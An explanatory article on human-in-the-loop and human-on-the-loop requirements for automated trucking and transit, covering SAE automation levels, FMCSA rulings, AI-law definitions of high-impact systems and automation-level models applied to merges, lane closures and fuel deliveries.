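# Human-in-the-loop requirements in automated trucking and passenger transit, and their effect on safety

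## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a vehicle that drives itself?

A human-in-the-loop requirement for vehicles is a law or rule that lets an automated truck, bus or taxi run only while a person supervises it, usually from a seat inside. Legislators, unions, trucking companies and researchers disagree over whether such requirements should exist, most sharply over heavy trucks in the United States. The dispute is harder to settle because "human in the loop" can refer to someone who steers, someone who watches a computer steer, or someone at a desk in another state who gives the computer guidance when prompted. A law that requires one of these roles does not necessarily require the others.

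### One trip, six arrangements

A loaded tractor-trailer might leave a warehouse, take a short stretch of local road to an interstate highway, travel 200 miles and exit near a second warehouse. Some developers planned to run trucks on the highway part of such a trip, from exit to exit, with nobody aboard and, where necessary, to have a human drive them off the highway, according to *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), a notice from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate truck and bus companies in the United States.

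Suppose road workers have closed a truck's lane on the highway and are waving traffic onto the shoulder, and an hour later one of the truck's tyres fails. The table shows who handles each problem. "ADS" stands for automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions.

| Arrangement | Open highway | Closed lane | Failed tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
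| Driver with assistance | Truck holds lane and speed; driver watches the road | Driver steers around | Driver pulls over and sets out warning triangles |
| On-board operator | ADS drives; licensed operator monitors | ADS finds a way through, or operator takes over | ADS or operator stops the truck; operator sets out triangles |
| Attendant only | ADS drives; attendant has no driving duty | ADS finds a way through, or stops | ADS stops the truck; attendant can set out triangles and check the cargo |
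| Remote assistant | ADS drives | ADS stops; assistant advises on a path; ADS drives it | ADS stops the truck; assistant can talk to police and first responders |
| Remote driver | ADS drives, or remote driver does | Remote driver steers past over a data link | ADS or remote driver stops the truck |
| Nobody | ADS drives | ADS finds a way through, or stops until a crew comes | ADS stops the truck and a crew comes out |

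One trip can fall under several rows of the table. A human might drive on local roads, then move to the sleeper berth while the truck drives itself on the highway. In FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*, Jeff Loftus, who headed FMCSA's technology division, described a driver and an automated system working as a team and switching back and forth, as two human drivers do on long hauls today.

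A person's legal duties depend on their role. Federal hours-of-service rules limit a freight driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift. In 2019, FMCSA took the preliminary view that anyone at the controls, in the cab or remotely, should log driving time. Someone who is working but not responsible for taking control would log time on duty but not driving, and someone in the sleeper berth could log that time as a resting team driver does. FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations* reported that the truck maker Navistar wanted the attendant's position clarified, arguing in comments that a person aboard only to inspect cargo should not count as a driver.

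FMCSA's supplementary notice *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023) distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver does not sit at the vehicle's own controls but can operate it. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, but never operates the throttle, steering or turn signals. The agency said remote drivers should meet the same rules as drivers in the cab, including those on licences, drug testing, working hours and medical fitness. It asked which of those rules should apply to remote assistants and how many trucks one assistant may look after at once, but did not settle either question.

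### What the levels of automation measure

Whether a vehicle needs any of these people depends first on how much of the driving its designers built it to do. The usual scale for measuring this comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's definitions in 2017. (Railways have a separate scale, the grades of automation.) SAE's scale divides up the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events, such as a stalled car or a worker with a flag.

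- **Level 0:** the driver performs the whole task, even if the vehicle has active safety systems.
- **Level 1:** the system steers or controls speed, but not both at once.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, while the driver detects and responds to events and supervises the system.
- **Level 3:** an ADS performs the whole task, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system asks, or when something else in the vehicle fails.
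- **Level 4:** an ADS performs the whole task and also handles its own failures, within stated conditions, and its designers expect nobody to respond to a request for help.
- **Level 5:** the same as Level 4, with no limit on conditions.

The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain. According to FMCSA, its description should cover at least the types of road, geographic area, range of speeds, weather, time of day, and any other constraints. For the truck on this trip, the domain might be interstate highways in one region, at speeds up to the legal limit, in any weather less severe than snow.

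Fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its design domain. Either a person continues driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains in that state. For example, a truck stopped on the shoulder of an interstate has reached a minimal risk condition, but passing traffic could still hit it.

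Levels 2 and 3 depend on a person in different ways. At Level 2 the truck keeps its lane and speed, but the driver is responsible for noticing a road worker. If the driver looks away, no one else is assigned that task. At Level 3 the ADS monitors the road, so the person need not watch it continuously but must be ready to take over when the system asks. Without that person, the system can reach the limit of its abilities and request help when no one is there to respond. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so its design does not rely on a person in the seat.

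A Level 4 truck can drive itself only within its design domain. If snow begins to fall on a truck built for clear weather, the truck should be able to stop safely without a person, but the freight still has to get to the warehouse. FMCSA observed that a Level 4 truck at the limit of its domain may need a human driver, in the cab or remote, to continue. Only Level 5 would remove that need, and Loftus called Level 5 "more of a myth", expecting Level 4 trucks on specific routes for a long time instead.

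Regulators divide this scale at two different points. The Department of Transportation generally separates Levels 0 to 2 from Levels 3 to 5, based on whether the human or the system is mainly responsible for monitoring the road. For trucks, FMCSA divides the scale between Levels 3 and 4, because federal rules still require a licensed driver at the controls of a Level 3 truck at all times, even though the truck has an ADS.

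A law can also require a licensed operator in a Level 4 truck. The truck stays at Level 4, since the level describes what its designers built it to do without help. The law adds a second safeguard that the design does not rely on, which raises the question of what kind of safeguard a person in that seat can be.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who ask for a human in the loop do not all mean the same role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human gives responses that help train the system. The operator in an automated truck resembles the one in aviation, though the phrase itself rather suggests someone who authorises actions.

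Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a cleaner distinction, based on what the person causes rather than where the person sits. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution. A human is *on* the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the human can prevent, change or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. An older, influential scale of automation has one step at which a computer acts if the human approves, and a next step at which the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On that scale, the difference is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a difference in kind. If the human does nothing, the computer waits at the first step but acts at the second.

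A rough test of whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to imagine that they have fallen asleep. The person is in the loop if the truck then stays behind a slow van because nobody has confirmed the lane change, and on the loop if the truck overtakes anyway.

The human's role can differ from one function of a self-driving car to the next, as Baum and Laux show. A car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes has a human in the loop for lane changes. If it also reroutes around traffic unless someone objects, the same human is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so supervising it in real time means very little, but a person who can adjust how sensitively the brakes react still influences the outcome in advance. Baum and Laux count such adjustment as a third way of being on the loop, alongside live monitoring and periodic review of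 past performance.

Applying this test to the people on the truck trip gives some slightly odd results. The remote driver who steers past the closed lane is in the loop, as any ordinary driver is. A Level 2 driver is on the loop for lane-keeping, which continues without them, and in the loop for the hazards that only they are assigned to notice. The attendant is neither in nor on the loop for driving. The on-board operator of a Level 4 truck is on the loop, although this is the person most people picture when they hear "human in the loop". The remote assistant never touches a control but is in the loop whenever the truck has stopped and cannot go on without advice.

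An on-board requirement therefore calls for supervision from on the loop, though its supporters may call it a human-in-the-loop law. It requires a licensed person to sit in the vehicle, monitor it and be able to take over, but it does not require the ADS to get that person's approval before it merges, brakes or overtakes. A law that put the operator in the loop would have to prohibit the truck from making some manoeuvre until the operator had confirmed it. Such a rule is conceivable for lane changes but would be absurd for braking.

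A law that forbids the truck to set off without an operator does not by itself make the operator a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, which concerns what the system can do. Unless the law also requires an interlock, such as a seat sensor, the software could run the whole route with the cab empty. Baum and Laux do accept that the classification depends on which process one picks out, so one could still call the operator a gate on a larger scale. But the main reason for having an operator there concerns what happens on the road, where the role is corrective.

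When a truck needs a person's approval before it acts, a distracted person delays it, whereas a truck with a distracted person on the loop carries on even if it is making a mistake. Someone who approves every request by reflex is in the loop but oversees nothing, so requiring approval is not better in general. According to Baum and Laux, a human overseer has to be systematically prepared, in a position to monitor consciously, and able to intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially. A statute that requires only a licensed person in the seat puts someone in a position to monitor, but does not ensure that they are prepared, attentive, or able to intervene effectively.

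### Does US law already require a human driver?

FMCSA no longer interprets its rules as requiring a human behind the wheel of a Level 4 truck operating inside its design domain. In September 2017 the agency said that, under its rules, "a trained commercial driver must be behind the wheel at all times" unless it had granted a waiver or exemption. By March 2018 it was reconsidering. It pointed out that no specific text in the regulations required a driver behind the wheel, and asked for comments. Technology companies urged it to confirm that the rules did not expressly require a human at all times. Many other commenters opposed driverless vehicles in general without addressing what the rules meant.

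In October 2018 the Department of Transportation announced that it would read the words "driver" and "operator" as including an automated system. FMCSA applied this to trucks and buses in its notice of May 2019. The agency reasoned that because the regulations do not require a human driver to be present, it would no longer assume that the driver is always human or that a human is on board. This reading covers only vehicles with a Level 4 or Level 5 automated driving system, and a Level 4 vehicle must be within its design domain. The company that runs the truck stays under federal oversight whether or not a human is driving, and FMCSA was inclined to keep its licensing rules for anyone who might have to take control on a public road.

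The argument's weak point is that it relies on what the rules leave out. They date from a time when every truck had a driver, and may omit the requirement for a human only because nobody thought it needed stating. FMCSA itself had read the same text the opposite way two years earlier. Presumably for this reason, the American Trucking Associations agreed with the new reading but also asked the agency to codify it, as FreightWaves reported. The Truckload Carriers Association accepted that a future "driver" might not be human, but maintained that every vehicle should have a human operator present. These positions are compatible because the first is about how to interpret the word "driver" and the second is about policy.

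FMCSA has not codified its interpretation. It requested comments in 2018, 2019 and February 2023, and sent a draft proposal to the White House for review in December 2023. The Department of Transportation released a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026, but *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) notes that it changes no regulations and that FMCSA was still developing its proposal. In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposed rule as forthcoming, with a target date of August 2026 that had already passed. Once published, the proposal would have to go through another round of comments before a final rule.

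Meanwhile, FMCSA has had to deal with physical duties that software cannot perform, even if the law treats an ADS as the driver. One regulation provides that when a truck stops on a highway "the driver shall" place warning devices around it within 10 minutes, at set distances measured in paces. The developer Aurora asked in 2023 to use beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after the agency granted temporary relief. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption that covers carriers running Level 4 trucks generally.

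The federal baseline for driverless trucks is a 2019 interpretation and an exemption that expires in October 2031. Neither requires a person in the cab of a Level 4 truck operating within its design domain. Such a requirement would need a new rule or statute, and bills in state legislatures and Congress are meant to impose it.

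## What counts as a high-impact task?

Any law that requires a person to oversee automated driving has to specify whether it covers every trip or only the tasks where a failure could do serious harm. General laws on artificial intelligence (AI) already use the labels "high-impact" and "high-risk" for such tasks, and some require human oversight of them. These laws cover less of road and rail transport than their wording suggests. The American definition binds only federal agencies, and when South Korea's law took effect, the government had not yet applied the label to any service. The European Union's definition can make a truck's driving software high-risk, but the EU's article on human oversight does not directly apply to that software.

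### The American definition

In 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, told federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI in a memorandum numbered M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
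- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and several involve transport. One covers vehicle movements on land, at sea, in the air or underground that could cause significant injury. Another covers traffic control and "other systems controlling physical transit", and a third includes the transport of hazardous chemicals. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition can rebut the presumption in writing.

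A federal agency that ran its own driverless trucks would therefore have to presume that the driving software was high-impact. It would need to test the software before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use and train the people who operate it. It would also have to provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices, and has no waiver, must stop using the AI. The memorandum does not impose these duties on private carriers doing the same work.

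OMB allows an agency to class AI as high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a person does not take a system out of the category. However, OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. The memorandum would therefore cover a train-dispatching program that learned from data but not one that follows fixed rules, even though a wrong decision by either could put two trains on the same track.

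### South Korea and Level 4 vehicles

South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to companies. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. As the legal publisher Chambers explains in *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system is high-impact if it can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the sectors the Act names, which include energy, healthcare, nuclear power, transportation and education. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, shows that the government can add further areas by presidential decree.

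A Level 4 truck seems to meet both conditions, since it is used for transportation and its failure could kill someone. Yet Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government considered no domestic service high-impact at the time, though vehicles at Level 4 or above could qualify in future.

The gap may be explained by the news report's description of high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, where decisions made without human intervention could significantly affect people's rights or safety. If officials apply the definition this way, a company might exempt a Level 4 truck from the category by putting an operator in the cab, even if the operator did not watch the road. It is unclear whether this would work, because the two conditions Chambers sets out do not include the absence of a human.

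Companies that operate high-impact AI in South Korea must notify users in advance and adopt safety and reliability measures, including risk management plans, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The definition of high-impact AI does not address who is inside a vehicle. If the government classified Level 4 trucks as high-impact, that alone would not require a person on board.

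### High-risk in Europe, but outside the oversight article

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its stated aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Baum and Laux read the article as calling for a person on the loop rather than in it. On that reading, a truck would not have to wait for approval before each manoeuvre, even if Article 14 applied to trucks.

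Whether it applies depends on which of the Act's two routes makes a system high-risk. The first covers areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Driving software would normally fall under the second route.

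The EU amended its definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component counts if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system does not have a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product.

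A single truck can therefore contain software of both kinds. Its emergency braking system is a safety component. A program that finds the cheapest route probably is not, although it might become one if a mistake could send a tall trailer under a low bridge.

The Act's requirements for a high-risk system depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. Section A includes the laws on toys and lifts, and the requirements generally apply to AI in those products. Section B includes the laws under which authorities approve motor vehicles and rail equipment. For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply", which leaves out Article 14, on human oversight. Some provisions on supervised test programmes may also apply in limited cases.

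Article 6(1) classifies the truck's driving software as high-risk, but the truck's maker has no direct duty under Article 14 to provide for human oversight. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments kept this arrangement.

A human oversight requirement can also arrive indirectly, because the AI Act amends vehicle and rail laws. The 2026 amendment to aviation law, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), shows how this works. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules about AI safety components in aviation, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, "shall be taken into account". The AI Act uses the same method for vehicles and trains. Officials must consider the requirements, but they can presumably adapt them to the product. If the EU comes to require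 human oversight of automated trucks, the details will probably come from vehicle approval law.

The EU went further in 2026 by moving its machinery law from Section A to Section B. The recital quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a move "to a sectoral approach". Article 14 may now not apply directly to a driverless warehouse forklift, just as it does not apply directly to the truck the forklift loads. However, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law.

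Article 60a, also new, lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products. The developer must agree a testing plan with the relevant authority. The tests are meant to check whether a system conforms with Articles 8 to 15, including the oversight requirement in Article 14. Engineers could therefore test a truck against that requirement even though it does not directly bind the truck's maker. The duties for systems in the Annex III areas apply from 2 December 2027, and the classification of product safety components as high-risk applies from 2 August 2028.

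### A loan can wait and a brake cannot

These definitions cover both decisions that affect people's rights and risks to physical safety. In the United States, OMB's 2024 *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* set minimum practices for two separate categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The 2025 memorandum merged them into the single high-impact category, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. South Korea's list likewise includes both student assessment and transportation, and Article 14 mentions fundamental rights in the same sentence as health and safety.

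Human review suits decisions about rights fairly well. The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to give affected people access to timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. If software wrongly refuses someone a housing loan, an official can reopen the file and grant the loan. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Baum and Laux note that many people read this as requiring a human in the loop. An organisation can also have someone review a batch of decisions and correct any errors before any of them takes effect.

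A truck about to hit a stopped car does not have time to wait for a person to approve braking. At 65 miles per hour, it travels about 15 metres in half a second. The person would have to notice the request, understand the scene and respond while the truck was still closing on the car, so the approval step would delay braking even if the person always gave the right answer. Later review cannot undo a collision, although investigators can find out why it happened and engineers can change the software.

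OMB recognises this problem in a footnote, where it says that requiring human approval would not be practicable when an automated safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm. Agencies must still work out what oversight and accountability are appropriate. They can also waive a minimum practice if a written assessment shows that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall. The memorandum thus allows for the possibility that a human oversight measure makes a system more dangerous.

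That possibility is a problem for any rule that simply adds more human involvement as risk increases. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose such a framework, recommending a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. They accept that review can cause delays when time is short, but their worked examples are bank loans, predictions of student performance and patient scheduling, where a delay is usually tolerable. A truck maker that followed the framework literally would supervise the choice of route more lightly and require a person to approve emergency braking, because a failure there can kill, even though braking is the decision that leaves the least time for approval.

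Whether a decision concerns rights or safety also does not determine how reversible or urgent it is. Deporting someone to a country where they are in danger is a decision about rights that is very hard to undo, while deciding whether a tanker should set off in a storm is a safety decision that leaves hours for discussion.

### Four properties in five transport tasks

"High impact" runs together four properties that can vary independently:

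- **Severity:** how badly a failure could hurt someone.
- **Exposure:** how many people one failure could hurt.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo a wrong action before it does lasting harm.
- **Time to act:** how long a person has between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which stepping in would help.

The table applies these properties to five tasks. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

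| Task | Severity | Exposure | Reversibility | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Death or serious injury | Usually a few people; more on a bus | None after a collision | A second or so, often less |
| Choosing a route around a closure | Usually a delay; worse if the route has a low bridge or weak road | Usually few | High until the truck enters a road where it cannot turn | Minutes, if the truck can wait safely |
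| Hauling fuel | Death from fire or explosion | Possibly many people near the road | None after a major fire | Hours before departure; seconds in a developing crash |
| School bus stop | Death of a child | Children at the stop and on board | None after a child is struck | As long as needed before moving off; seconds if a car fails to stop |
| Dispatching a train | Deaths in a collision or derailment | Possibly hundreds | High while the train waits; low once it is moving into danger | Minutes before departure; much less afterwards |

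Emergency braking and the school bus stop have similar entries for severity and reversibility, but a person can do much more at the bus stop. While the bus is stationary, an attendant can check the doors, count the children who have crossed and confirm that nobody is in front of the wheels. A designer could put the attendant in the loop by preventing the bus from moving until they confirmed that the road was clear. This would add a few seconds to each stop.

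Whether a task suits human approval depends on what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer. An approval step works at the bus stop because doing nothing is reasonably safe there. The same is often true of a train waiting at a signal, where a dispatcher's hesitation causes a delay but the wrong permission may cause a collision. Emergency braking is a poor fit for human approval because waiting is dangerous.

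A single task can also contain decisions with different time limits, as the children's bus shows. If a driver ignores the bus's stop sign, a person on board may have only seconds to warn a child. An attendant who is good at the first job, which requires patience and a careful count, may not be quick enough to give that warning. People's expectations may be another reason to want somebody there. OMB's list of risk factors includes the use of AI where those affected reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible, as many parents probably do with a school bus.

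Fuel haulage is harder to classify because it is a whole trip rather than a single decision. The cargo makes a crash more severe and endangers more people, but if the software fails to see a stopped car, the operator has no more time to brake than in a truck full of furniture, and probably less room for error. Hauling fuel also involves slower tasks, such as inspecting the valves before departure, refusing to leave in bad weather, and keeping bystanders away from a leak. A lawmaker might reasonably require people for those tasks without believing that they could correct a sudden driving error in time.

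This matters for US bills that select trips by their cargo or passengers. Knowing the cargo or passengers helps a good deal in estimating the possible harm, but much less in identifying which part of the trip a person could make safer.

Choosing a route around a closure has the least serious typical outcome of the five, but it is one of the best suited to human help. The truck can stop somewhere safe while a person studies a map, asks the road workers what is happening or checks the height of a bridge. Software that makes this choice only for efficiency might not count as a safety component under the EU's revised definition. The definition could therefore exclude a decision that a person is well placed to improve, although the benefit would usually be reducing delay rather than saving a life.

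Exposure also depends on how many trucks share the same software. One braking failure usually endangers a few people, but if a carrier runs the same software on every truck in its fleet, a flaw in how that software recognises stopped cars puts many more people at risk, a few at a time. An operator in one cab can at best correct for the flaw in that truck. Someone who reviews records from the whole fleet is more likely to spot a pattern, and can have the software changed or the trucks taken off the road. OMB's requirements for testing and periodic human review seem better suited to flaws of this kind than an approval button.

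Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite Green's broader 2022 criticism of governments' use of algorithms. Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies can lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He proposed making institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main check. His conclusion does not apply to every transport task, since a person at a school bus stop can check the road before the bus moves. It is more plausible for tasks where the overseer rarely needs to act and has only a second to do so.

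A legislature that classes fuel haulage as high-impact has good reason to want the driving overseen, because a failure could kill many people. But a high-impact classification does not mean that an operator in the cab could prevent the failure. That depends on how much warning the operator gets, whether they are watching at the time, and whether they can still stop the truck.

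## How should the level of automation be matched to the task?

Engineers have argued since at least 1951 about which parts of a job to give to a machine, and their schemes still shape proposals for automated trucks. Most of the schemes include a person in slow decisions, such as how to get past a closed lane, because the person has time to help. They differ on fast, dangerous decisions. Some include a person because a mistake could kill someone, while others leave the person out because nobody could respond in time.

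### Who does what better

In 1951, while planning research on air navigation and traffic control, a team led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. The team considered people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It considered machines better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

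The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, adapts the list to driving in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). In its version, machines are faster, more consistent and able to sense things people cannot, such as infrared light, while people cope better with ambiguity and highly varied scenes. On a truck, the machine would control the distance to the car ahead, and a person would work out what a road worker's wave means.

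Such lists go out of date. The ITF's table, which draws on work from 2014 and 2017, lists software as using deductive reasoning and as poor at recognising complex patterns. Yet the same report explains that machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and that deep learning does well at computer vision. A designer who relied on the table today might give people some tasks that software now does better.

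The list is also hard to reconcile with requirements to keep a human operator on board. The ITF says machines are consistent at tasks that need constant vigilance, and Fitts's team already doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment efficiently, though it offered this as a hypothesis to test. Such monitoring is the main job of an operator in a Level 4 truck. Taken literally, the list implies that the person should drive while a machine monitors for mistakes, as automatic emergency braking does.

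### Ten steps between person and machine

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. (Calling them steps avoids confusion with SAE's levels.) Later writers usually print a condensed version:

1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
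3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
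10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person.

The scale describes the options without recommending any. It is separate from SAE's scale. A Level 4 truck that overtakes without requesting human input is at step 7 or above for overtaking, but it could be at step 5 for passing a closed lane.

A system may operate at a different step in practice than its designer intended. For example, a truck that gives the driver one second to veto a lane change is designed for step 6. If the driver needs two seconds to check the mirrors and object, the veto always comes too late, and the truck is effectively at step 7.

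### Four stages of a decision

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A blind-spot warning, for example, automatically acquires information but leaves the choice of action to the driver.

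A designer using the model proposes a level of automation for each stage, then considers whether it would overload the person, leave them unaware of what is happening, make them complacent or let their skills fade. The designer also considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong choice would be and how easily the parts fit together, and changes the level if necessary. The model has no formula for weighing these factors. Its general guidance is to automate the gathering and analysis of information more freely, provided the automation is reliable, and to be more cautious about automating a choice when an error would have serious consequences.

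Aviation applies this caution more strictly. Under a human-factors standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers may automate a function only if this improves performance "without reducing human involvement". The standard also requires that the user stay in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. A truck designed to run with an empty cab would not meet this standard, even if it drove safely.

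Intermediate levels of automation are appealing partly because they might keep the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a dynamic control task, describes them as a way to improve awareness and reduce the problems that arise when the operator is out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning are more doubtful. They agree with an earlier critic that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real life. A level chosen with the 2000 model is therefore best treated as a guess to test with real drivers.

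### A merge, a closed lane and a tanker delivery

For example, a truck may join a highway from a ramp at 45 miles per hour while traffic in the nearest lane moves at 65. Sensors can measure the position and speed of every vehicle around the truck, including those its mirrors miss, and software can predict where each gap will be in a few seconds. Under the model, both stages are good candidates for automation if the equipment is reliable. Steering into the gap also suits automation. But choosing the wrong gap could cause a fatal crash, so step 5 seems appropriate for that decision under the model, where the truck proposes a gap and the driver approves it.

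Approval is difficult here because the gap is moving. Traffic passes the truck at about 9 metres per second, so if the driver takes two seconds to check and approve, the gap moves 18 metres, most of the length of a tractor-trailer. The software could propose a gap further back, but the driver would then be approving a prediction of where the gap will be. Or the driver could approve the merge in advance and let the software pick the gap. That puts the choice of gap at step 7, and a driver who never picks one may be out of practice when the software fails.

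The model fits a closed lane better. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect the cones and the worker with a flag. Analysis is the weak stage, because the software must work out whether a wave means "stop" or "come on", and whether to follow a worker who directs the truck onto the shoulder. A wrong choice could kill someone, so step 4 or 5 again seems right, and this time the truck can usually wait for an answer. It then drives the approved path slowly by itself.

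The person needs a way to see the road independently of the software, as well as a button to press. If the software has missed a worker standing behind a van, someone who sees only the software's picture of the road will probably miss the worker too, but an operator in the cab can look out of the window.

Delivering fuel to a filling station is slower still. Gauges measure the fuel on the truck and the space left in the underground tank, and software checks that the load will fit. Opening the wrong valve could start a fire or put diesel in a petrol tank, but the truck is parked, and a person has minutes to check the hose, the label on the tank and whether anyone nearby is smoking. Step 5 therefore has very little downside here. Only an imminent overflow calls for a fast decision, and a valve that closes by itself is a better safeguard against it than a person who has to notice a gauge.

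The model therefore assigns different levels of automation to the delivery and the drive to the station, during which the tanker has to merge like any other truck.

### When nobody can decide in time

A second choice arises during the merge if the car ahead brakes hard after the truck has begun to move over. The truck then has perhaps a second to brake, swerve back or do both. An error could have the worst possible consequences. Under the model, choices with such serious consequences should be automated cautiously, which suggests leaving this one to a person.

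On the ten-step scale, however, steps 1 to 5 all make the truck wait for a human decision that would come too late, and step 6 allows a veto that nobody could use in time. Only steps 7 to 10 let the truck act soon enough. Moving down the scale normally gives up some speed for better judgement, but here it would add delay without improving the decision.

Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high levels of automation where an operator has too little time to respond, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. The rule of thumb that people take from these researchers' caution, that higher stakes call for more human control, fails in such cases because it leaves out this exception.

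If a person cannot make a choice, high stakes are a reason to demand better evidence that the software can. A carrier could also run the truck more slowly to give everyone more time to react, or keep it off roads where it would need to brake harder than it can. Putting an operator in the cab does not make a trip acceptable if neither the software nor a person can handle an emergency on part of the route.

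The ITF divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational functions. Strategic functions, such as choosing the destination and waypoints, come before or outside real-time driving. Tactical functions involve interpreting the scene and planning movements, and operational functions control steering and speed. People can usually make strategic choices in time, and machines have to make many operational adjustments without human approval. Most of the difficult cases are tactical, because the time a person has to decide may range from a minute at a closed lane to a few seconds at a merge.

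### Proposals that tie oversight to risk

Some recent proposals base the level of human involvement on risk without accounting for how much time a person has to respond. Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework increases human involvement with risk, which they score by how much an AI system influences a decision and how serious an error would be. At the highest scores, a human is "in command" and the software only advises. For automated vehicles, they say that everyday navigation can be automated, but safety-critical manoeuvres "such as collision avoidance" require human confirmation or strict human authority.

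The mismatch with braking arises because the framework scores an error by its severity, its probability and whether anyone could detect it before harm occurs, but not by how quickly someone must respond. Errors that are hard to detect in time score higher, so the framework adds a person in the cases where a person is least likely to catch the error.

The ITF also recommends tiers of oversight, mainly by regulators, that are stricter for riskier uses. Regulators would map the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and take extra precaution where the possible harm is severe. The ITF lists human oversight among its principles for automated vehicles, yet it defines these vehicles as ones that need no human involvement in driving within their design domain. The ITF calls for new methods of assessment where software is weak at reasoning or perception. These include randomised test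 scenarios, so that manufacturers cannot tune a vehicle to a known set, and mandatory reporting of incidents and distances driven.

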